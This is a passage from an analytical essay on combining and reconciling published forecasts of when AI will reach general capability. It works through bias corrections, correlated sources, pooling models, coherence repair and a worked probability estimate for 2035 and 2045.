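| FrontierMath | 5 | 2031 | 2037 | 2050 |
| Time horizon | 12 | 2028 | 2033 | 2050 |

The factor of 5 comes from FrontierMath, where in 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, in about a fifth of the expected time. The factor of 12 comes from the time horizon, which reached 3.1 hours in 18 days, when the growth rate the experts expected would have taken about seven and a half months. The second correction is not credible, because it depends on one strong model whose result METR happened to publish that week. The first is more plausible, but it still uses a single mathematics benchmark as a guide to every non-physical job. Because nobody has measured k, the corrected date could fall almost anywhere between 2031 and 2050.

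Biases also differ between kinds of question. An analysis from the funder Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in ESPAI's 2016 round and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall, so adjusting them for excessive caution would have made them less accurate.

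Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and adjusting their forecasts for past errors then counts the same surprise twice. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the outcome before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts in 2022, but they now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Moving the superforecasters' dates earlier because of the 2022 results would widen that two-year gap.

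Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a systematic problem with AI. They may be right, because one surprise can cause a long run of misses in the same direction. A modest correction still seems better than none for ESPAI's 2023 respondents, who haven't had the chance to make their own. The original date should stay next to the corrected one, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from a guess about k.

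### How many sources there really are

Accurate sources add little to each other if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that n sources forecast the same milestone, that their errors are typically equally large, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent sources it would be σ² / n. The correlated sources are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

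effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent sources. If each source is typically off by ten years, their average is typically off by more than nine years, compared with about four and a half if the sources were independent.

| Correlation | 5 sources | 20 sources | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
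| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1/ρ. When the correlation is high, adding more sources of the same kind barely improves the estimate, and one source that makes different mistakes helps more than a dozen that share the same ones.

Agreement between sources can be misleading when they share errors. Suppose every source has a shared error of typically nine years, because nobody foresees some breakthrough or obstacle, and a separate error of its own of typically four and a half years. The sources' total errors then have a correlation of 0.8. The published dates will differ only by the separate errors, so they will be fairly close together even though the whole cluster may be nine years off.

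Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, and it can't be estimated from one milestone that hasn't arrived. There are good reasons to think it is high. When Mayland forecast the Millennium Prize question, the biggest influence on him was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Averaging Mayland's forecast with Hassabis's would count Hassabis's view twice. On the same question, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave medians of 20.4% and 20.5% for 2030. Both groups had the same background material and the same news, so their close agreement is weak evidence that either was right. Differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were also small.

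The same people also appear in several sources. Todd wrote an article on AGI timelines for 80,000 Hours, sits on the LEAP panel, and scored everyone else's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts come from three people who share a model. AI forecasting systems, which Alexander says now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, probably overlap even more because they learn from much the same text. It makes sense to group such sources into clusters, give each cluster one weight, and divide that weight among its members.

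More elaborate weights need a precise value for ρ. For two sources with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the first that minimizes the expected squared error is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If one source is typically off by 8 years and the other by 12, the more accurate one gets 69% of the weight when their errors are independent and 86% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, it gets 124% and the other gets −24%. A negative weight pushes the average away from the less accurate source, which is reckless when the correlation is a guess. Murphy and colleagues observe that a simple median does quite well in many settings, despite a large literature on more sophisticated methods.

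### Who answers, and when they answered

Some shared errors come from who chooses to answer. Suppose half of all AI researchers have short timelines, and 20% of them reply to a survey, compared with 10% of the others. Two-thirds of the replies will come from people with short timelines, however many researchers are invited.

LEAP's organizers drew up lists of people whom policymakers might consult. By late 2025, 96 of the 881 people on the policy list had completed a survey (11%), but only 57 of the 1,640 on the industry list had (3.5%). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the panel resembled their original lists, and the main results didn't change. Reweighting adjusts for characteristics the researchers could observe, but it can't help if the industry staff who replied had views that were unusual among industry staff. Metaculus and the AI Digest survey don't start from a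 list of people, so nobody can say whom their participants represent.

Company leaders see results from unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have an incentive to give early dates, which can attract investors and staff. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI company with official timelines. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The post is skeptical of this forecast. Companies can also have reasons to understate progress. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because skill at hacking invites scrutiny, which was one reason the respondents' forecasts were too low. Todd's finding suggests treating company leaders' short-range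 statements as useful but a bit early, and gives no support for their longer-range ones.

LEAP pays its panelists partly for accuracy, which should encourage honest answers about 2027. The incentive is weak for a question about 2050, since most panelists won't wait decades to be paid.

Old forecasts are easier to spot. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 2022 tournament's participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Their median of 2060 for advanced AI is a useful record of what superforecasters thought then, but it should get no weight as a current opinion. Newer forecasts can also go out of date quickly. LEAP's AGI question closed in May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

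Discounting older forecasts would, however, give more weight to people who are unusually interested in AI. Of the sources compared at the start, only Metaculus and the AI Futures Project have published dates since September 2026, and they also have the most self-selected forecasters. The discount would therefore move the combined date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. LEAP could separate this effect from real changes of opinion by asking the same panelists its AGI question again.

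## Estimating wording, definition and source differences together

Correcting separately for definition, wording and source can count the same difference twice. Suppose one source's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 25 years later than another's. Correcting for the later source's stricter definition might remove 15 years, and correcting for its forecasters' tendency to expect slow progress might remove another 15. The corrections would then total 30 years, five more than the gap itself. A joint model avoids this by estimating all three effects together from all the answers.

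### A model of the wait

For each answer, the model uses the wait, which is the number of years until the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. It splits the logarithm of the wait into five parts:

log(wait) = common level + definition offset + format effect + source effect + error

In symbols, an answer about milestone m, in question format q, from source j, is

log T = μ + d(m) + f(q) + s(j) + e.

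One milestone is the reference and has an offset of zero. The format effects average to zero, and so do the source effects. The error e covers whatever is specific to one person's answer.

Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so an effect of 0.69 doubles the wait and an effect of −0.69 halves it. Multiplying suits timelines better than adding or subtracting years because it can't push a date into the past, and because a ten-year change is large for a wait of five years but small for a wait of a hundred.

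The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has enough data for a small version of the model. With high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the reference, the common level is the logarithm of 24 years. Grace and colleagues found a wait of 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years in the other format. These are 24 divided by 1.41 and 24 multiplied by 1.41, so the format effects are −0.35 and +0.35. Full automation of labor (FAOL) was 93 years away, about 3.9 times as far as HLMI, so its offset is 1.35. For FAOL in the fixed-probabilities format, the model predicts 24 × 3.9 / 1.41, or about 66 years. The median answer in Adamczewski's table is 70.

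The model does worse at the 10% point, where the format made much less difference to FAOL than to HLMI. A fuller model would let the format effect depend on the milestone. It would also need a separate term for the chance that the milestone never arrives, since an answer of "never" has no logarithm.

A source effect estimated from a few questions is unreliable. Partial pooling deals with this by moving each source's effect towards the average of all the sources, and moving it further if the source has less data:

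pooled effect = w × raw effect, with w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here τ is the typical size of a source effect, and v is the variance of the error in the raw estimate. Suppose τ is 0.3. One source has answered three questions, and its raw effect is 0.6 (waits 82% longer than average) with a typical error of 0.4. Then w is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16), or 36%, and the pooled estimate of its waits is 24% above average. If it had answered twelve questions and had the same raw effect, the typical error would be 0.2, w would be 69%, and the pooled estimate would be 51% above average.

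Election forecasters use the same idea. In 2005 the political scientist Simon Jackman combined the polls from an Australian election campaign by treating each result as the sum of voters' true support, the polling company's lean, and sampling error. The companies asked nearly the same question, and the election result eventually made the true support known. AI timeline sources ask different questions, and until a milestone arrives, a model can estimate only how far each source is from the others. A source effect of zero therefore means that the source's forecasts are typical, but they could still be wrong.

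### What the data can separate

Statisticians call an effect identified if collecting enough answers of the same kind would reveal its size. Whether an effect is identified depends on which people answered which questions.

| Data | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups answer one question in two formats | The format effect | HLMI in 17 or 34 years |
| Random groups from one pool forecast two milestones | The offset for that pool, if nothing else about the questions differs | HLMI and FAOL |
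| The same people forecast two milestones | The offset for each person | AGI and transformative AI in the 2022 tournament |
| Two groups answer an identical question | The source effect | Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel |
| Two groups answer different questions | Only the offset and the source effect combined | LEAP's AGI and Metaculus's "general AI" |

The last row describes most published AI timelines. The ordinary median forecast from experts on LEAP (the Forecasting Research Institute's panel) is that AGI is about 30 years away, while Metaculus's median for "general AI" is about four years away. LEAP's wait is 7.5 times as long. The definitions could explain the whole difference, with the two groups in complete agreement about AI, or the milestones could be equally difficult and the groups could disagree by a factor of 7.5. Any two factors with a product of 7.5 fit equally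 well, and more answers to the same two questions, however many, wouldn't favor one pair over another.

Partial pooling still produces an answer in this situation, but it can be misleading because the modeler's prior assumptions, not the forecasts, determine how the gap is split between definition and source. Suppose the modeler assumes that source effects are typically twice as large as definition offsets on the logarithmic scale. The model splits the gap in proportion to the squares of these assumed sizes, so the source effect gets four times as much of it as the offset. This gives an offset of a factor of 1.5 and a source effect of a factor of 5. The opposite assumption reverses the two estimates.

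If one group answered both questions, its answers would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the source. If LEAP's panelists put Metaculus's "general AI" 12 years away, their offset between the two questions would be a factor of 30/12, or 2.5, and they would differ from Metaculus's users on the same question by a factor of 12/4, or 3. Metaculus's users might have a different offset, though, just as superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament differed over the gap between AGI and transformative AI.

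### Carrying the ESPAI ratio to other forecasters

The factor of 3.9 between HLMI and FAOL may not apply in every case where one source asks about tasks and another about occupations. FAOL respondents considered a list of jobs first, and if that list caused most of the gap, it would be a mistake to apply the factor to forecasters who never saw one.

The ratio has also changed, from 2.7 in 2016 to 3.7 in 2022 and 3.9 in 2023. Multiplying the 2023 wait for HLMI by the 2022 ratio would have given 2113 for FAOL, which is three years off, whereas adding the 2022 gap of 104 years would have given 2151. But adding would have worked better from 2016 to 2022, with an error of 27 years compared with 39 for multiplying.

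The ratio also varies between groups of respondents. In the 2016 round, respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of AI researchers' jobs 3.6 times as far away as HLMI, compared with 1.7 times for those who had studied in North America.

The gap between FAOL and HLMI even depends on the probability chosen. In the raw fixed-probabilities answers, the median wait for FAOL was eight times the median wait for HLMI at the 10% point, 3.5 times at the 50% point and twice at the 90% point. In the averaged curves, the ratio rises from 3.5 at the 20% point to 9.4 at the 80% point, because the minority who doubt FAOL keep its average probability low for centuries.

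A factor of three or four is a reasonable guess for another survey of AI researchers with similar questions, but for LEAP's panelists or Metaculus's users it is only an example of how much difference wording can make. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI refers to "every primarily non-physical occupation", so LEAP's panelists may have thought about particular jobs, as the FAOL respondents did. The Institute could test whether this is one reason for LEAP's late date by showing half of the panel a version about tasks instead.

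### Matching quantiles, as exam boards do

Exam boards have a similar problem when two versions of a test differ in difficulty. Their solution, test equating, matches scores that have the same rank. If 60% of one group score below 27 on version A, and 60% of a comparable group score below 31 on version B, then 27 on A counts as 31 on B. In symbols, a score x on the first version becomes

e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)),

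where F(x) is the share of the first group scoring below x, and G⁻¹ finds the score with the same share below it in the second group.

ESPAI assigned respondents to groups at random, so the groups are comparable and the method works there. Adamczewski gives these times until a 50% chance, based on people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

| Rank among respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Ratio |
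|---|---|---|---|
| 15th percentile | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 |
| Median | 20 years | 70 years | 3.5 |
| 85th percentile | 50 years | 200 years | 4.0 |

Somebody who expects HLMI in 7 years therefore corresponds to somebody who expects FAOL in 20 years. Unlike a single offset, this method allows the conversion to differ between optimists and skeptics, and here it does, though only moderately. The method assumes that people would keep the same rank on both questions, which can't be checked with this survey because nobody answered both.

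Equating fails if the groups aren't comparable. For example, matching the medians of Metaculus and LEAP would convert a date of November 2030 for "general AI" to about 2057 for AGI. That conversion would be right only if the definitions explained the whole gap and Metaculus's users, who chose to take part, had the same beliefs about AI as LEAP's recruited panel.

When two groups of students take different versions of an exam, exam boards put some identical questions in both versions to measure how much the groups differ in ability. Forecasting platforms could also share questions to compare their forecasters. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, so a shared question about a benchmark would probably make the groups look more alike than they are. A question about a broad milestone with one fixed definition would be better.

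### Repairing forecasts that break the rules

Coherence repair uses only the logical relations between milestones, so it doesn't need comparable groups or people who answered twice. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a post on the blog M-Phi, explains the principle behind it, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2006. The method chooses the set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability while changing the experts' numbers least.

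Suppose a forecaster gives a harder milestone a 60% chance by 2040 and an easier one, which the harder one implies, only 50%. If x is the repaired probability for the harder milestone and y the one for the easier, the repair minimizes

(x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.5)², subject to x ≤ y.

The answer is 55% for both. The total squared error then falls whatever happens.

| What happens by 2040 | Error with 60% and 50% | Error with 55% and 55% |
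|---|---|---|
| Both milestones arrive | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Only the easier one arrives | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Neither arrives | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The guarantee applies to the total, so an individual forecast can still get worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues give an election example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The repair changes both to 45%. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, wrong by 5 percentage points, even though the pair as a whole is closer to the truth.

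The method can be extended to several experts who skip questions. According to Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, ordinary averaging requires every expert to be coherent and answer every question, while their method requires neither. Suppose one expert gives the easier milestone 50% and the harder one 30%, while another answers only about the harder one and says 80%. Both experts are coherent, but averaging gives 50% for the easier milestone and 55% for the harder, even though the harder one cannot be more likely. Minimizing the squared changes to all three answers gives 53% for both. A later paper, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, also gives more credible experts more weight, so that their numbers change less.

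Grace and colleagues removed sets of ESPAI answers in which the probability fell as the date got later. Repairing those answers instead could have saved some of the data. A respondent who gave 30% within ten years, 20% within twenty and 60% within fifty would have lost all three numbers, whereas averaging the first two would have changed the set to 25%, 25% and 60%. Removal is safer if the respondent misunderstood the question, and repair is better if they were just careless.

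If HLMI implies FAOL, the survey's headline results need repair too. They give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL about 17%. Repairing the curves with equal weights averages them, so both chances become about 34%, and the same happens at every date where HLMI has the higher probability. The result is the sort of merged curve that Adamczewski recommends, with the same drawback that it hides a large disagreement between the answers.

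Coherence repair changes nothing for LEAP and Metaculus. Neither LEAP's AGI nor Metaculus's "general AI" implies the other, so even probabilities of 1% for one and 99% for the other would be coherent. Most differences between published timelines are also not contradictions, so the repair doesn't resolve them.

### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

AI systems could provide the data that human panels lack. A single system can forecast every milestone in every format, with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers could estimate its offsets and format effects quite precisely. They can already check whether its forecasts are coherent, although they can't yet score its forecasts for 2045.

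Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models against ten rules of probability. OpenAI's o1-mini clearly broke the rule about harder and easier milestones in 27% of cases based on questions from forecasting platforms and 18% of cases based on news articles. More consistent systems also tended to be more accurate. The most informative rule was that the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, should equal the chance of both. On the platform questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error.

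Making forecasts more consistent doesn't seem to make them more accurate, though. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a system's forecasts to satisfy one rule, they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in how well the forecasts followed other rules. They also point out that a system that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the consistency tests.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a system's stated probabilities. For the forecaster who gave the harder milestone 60% and the easier one 50%, the winning strategy is to bet 50 cents on the easier milestone and 50 cents against the harder one, which guarantees a profit of 5 cents per dollar staked. The repair moved each forecast by the same amount, five percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit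 equals the size of the repair in general, if that size is measured as the largest change to any one probability.

Researchers asked 15 models about stock returns. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least, although the models were similarly accurate, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. This suggests that AI forecasters may not be free of wording effects. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was more favorable, concluding that most models already handled nested and mutually exclusive markets correctly. The tests may have differed in strictness, since a model can understand that one event implies another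 and still give slightly inconsistent numbers in separate conversations.

The most useful result for reconciling timelines comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested two ways to revise forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduced the average squared error by 2.8%. A second model, trained to read the system's reasoning on a group of related questions before revising the probabilities, reduced the error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7%.

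When two estimates conflict, the reasons behind them might show which one is wrong, even though the numbers alone don't. LEAP collects written rationales from its panelists. If many of them say their dates are late because the question requires a commercial product that covers every occupation, that would be evidence for a large definition offset. If they mostly doubt that AI will keep improving, the difference more likely comes from the forecasters.

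### A worked reconciliation

The following example estimates the chance of AGI, as LEAP defines it, by the end of 2035 and by the end of 2045. It uses LEAP's forecast, Metaculus's forecast for "general AI" and ESPAI's forecast for HLMI. The results are illustrative because nobody has measured the offsets or the right weights.

LEAP's forecast, converted to an overall chance, is 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line between those points gives 31% by 2045. The panel gave no date before 2039, so the figure for 2035 needs an assumption. A straight line from zero at the end of 2026 gives 14%, and a curve that starts more slowly would give about 11%.

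For ESPAI, interpolating linearly between the published points and removing the years that have already passed gives 19% by 2035 and 40% by 2045. HLMI has no offset because it includes physical work but doesn't need to be on sale, and these two differences shift the estimate in opposite directions.

Metaculus's quartiles for "general AI" are March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036, which give a 72% chance by the end of 2035. The year 2045 is beyond the last quartile, but extrapolating with a lognormal distribution for the wait gives 88% by then.

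Metaculus's forecast then needs an offset. An offset of 2 doubles the wait, on the view that covering every non-physical occupation with a product takes much longer than passing four tests. This moves Metaculus's median from November 2030 to November 2034. An offset of 3.9, a deliberately large value taken from ESPAI, moves it to mid-2042. The end of 2035 is 9.2 years after the forecast, so with an offset of 2, the chance of AGI by then is Metaculus's chance of "general AI" within half that time, or 4.6 years.

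| Input | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 14% | 31% |
| ESPAI | 19% | 40% |
| Metaculus, no offset | 72% | 88% |
| Metaculus, wait × 2 | 52% | 73% |
| Metaculus, wait × 3.9 | 34% | 54% |

Even the larger offset leaves Metaculus well above LEAP. In the joint model, the median waits differ by a factor of 7.5 without an offset, 3.8 with the smaller offset and 1.9 with the larger one. The remaining factor is the source effect, and its influence on the pooled estimate depends on the pooling weights.

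The results below are weighted means of the probabilities, starting with equal weights. The first alternative puts 60% on LEAP, the only source with a forecast of the target itself, and 20% on each of the other two. The second puts 60% on Metaculus, whose users could take account of the autumn's advances in mathematics, and 20% on each of the other two.

| Metaculus offset | Equal, 2035 | Equal, 2045 | 60% LEAP, 2035 | 60% LEAP, 2045 | 60% Metaculus, 2035 | 60% Metaculus, 2045 |
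|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 53% | 27% | 44% | 50% | 67% |
| Wait × 2 | 28% | 48% | 23% | 41% | 38% | 58% |
| Wait × 3.9 | 22% | 42% | 19% | 37% | 27% | 47% |

The choice of weights changes the results most. Without an offset, moving the 60% weight from LEAP to Metaculus raises the chance by 23 percentage points for both dates. With equal weights, going from no offset to the larger one lowers the chance by 13 points for 2035 and 11 for 2045.

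The effect of the offset also depends on how much weight Metaculus gets. The choice of offset changes the 2035 result by 23 points if Metaculus has 60% of the weight, but by only 8 if it has 20%. A good estimate of the offset therefore matters more to someone who trusts Metaculus most than to someone who trusts LEAP most. The offset could also be less than 1 for a forecaster who thinks assembling the model car is the hardest part of "general AI", which would push the results above those in the top row.

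A reader who finds both offsets equally plausible can average their rows, because the pooling rule is also an average. This gives 25% by 2035 and 45% by 2045.

Some of the other choices have little effect. Using 11% instead of 14% for LEAP in 2035 changes the equally weighted result by one point. Ignoring that LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 would add less than three points in 2045.

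ESPAI's wording matters more. The reconciliation used HLMI, but LEAP's definition is about occupations, so FAOL arguably matches it better. With the expired years removed, FAOL's probability is about 7% by 2035 and 14% by 2045. Using FAOL instead of HLMI lowers the equally weighted results without an offset from 35% to 31% for 2035 and from 53% to 44% for 2045. This choice changes the 2045 result almost as much as multiplying Metaculus's wait by 3.9.
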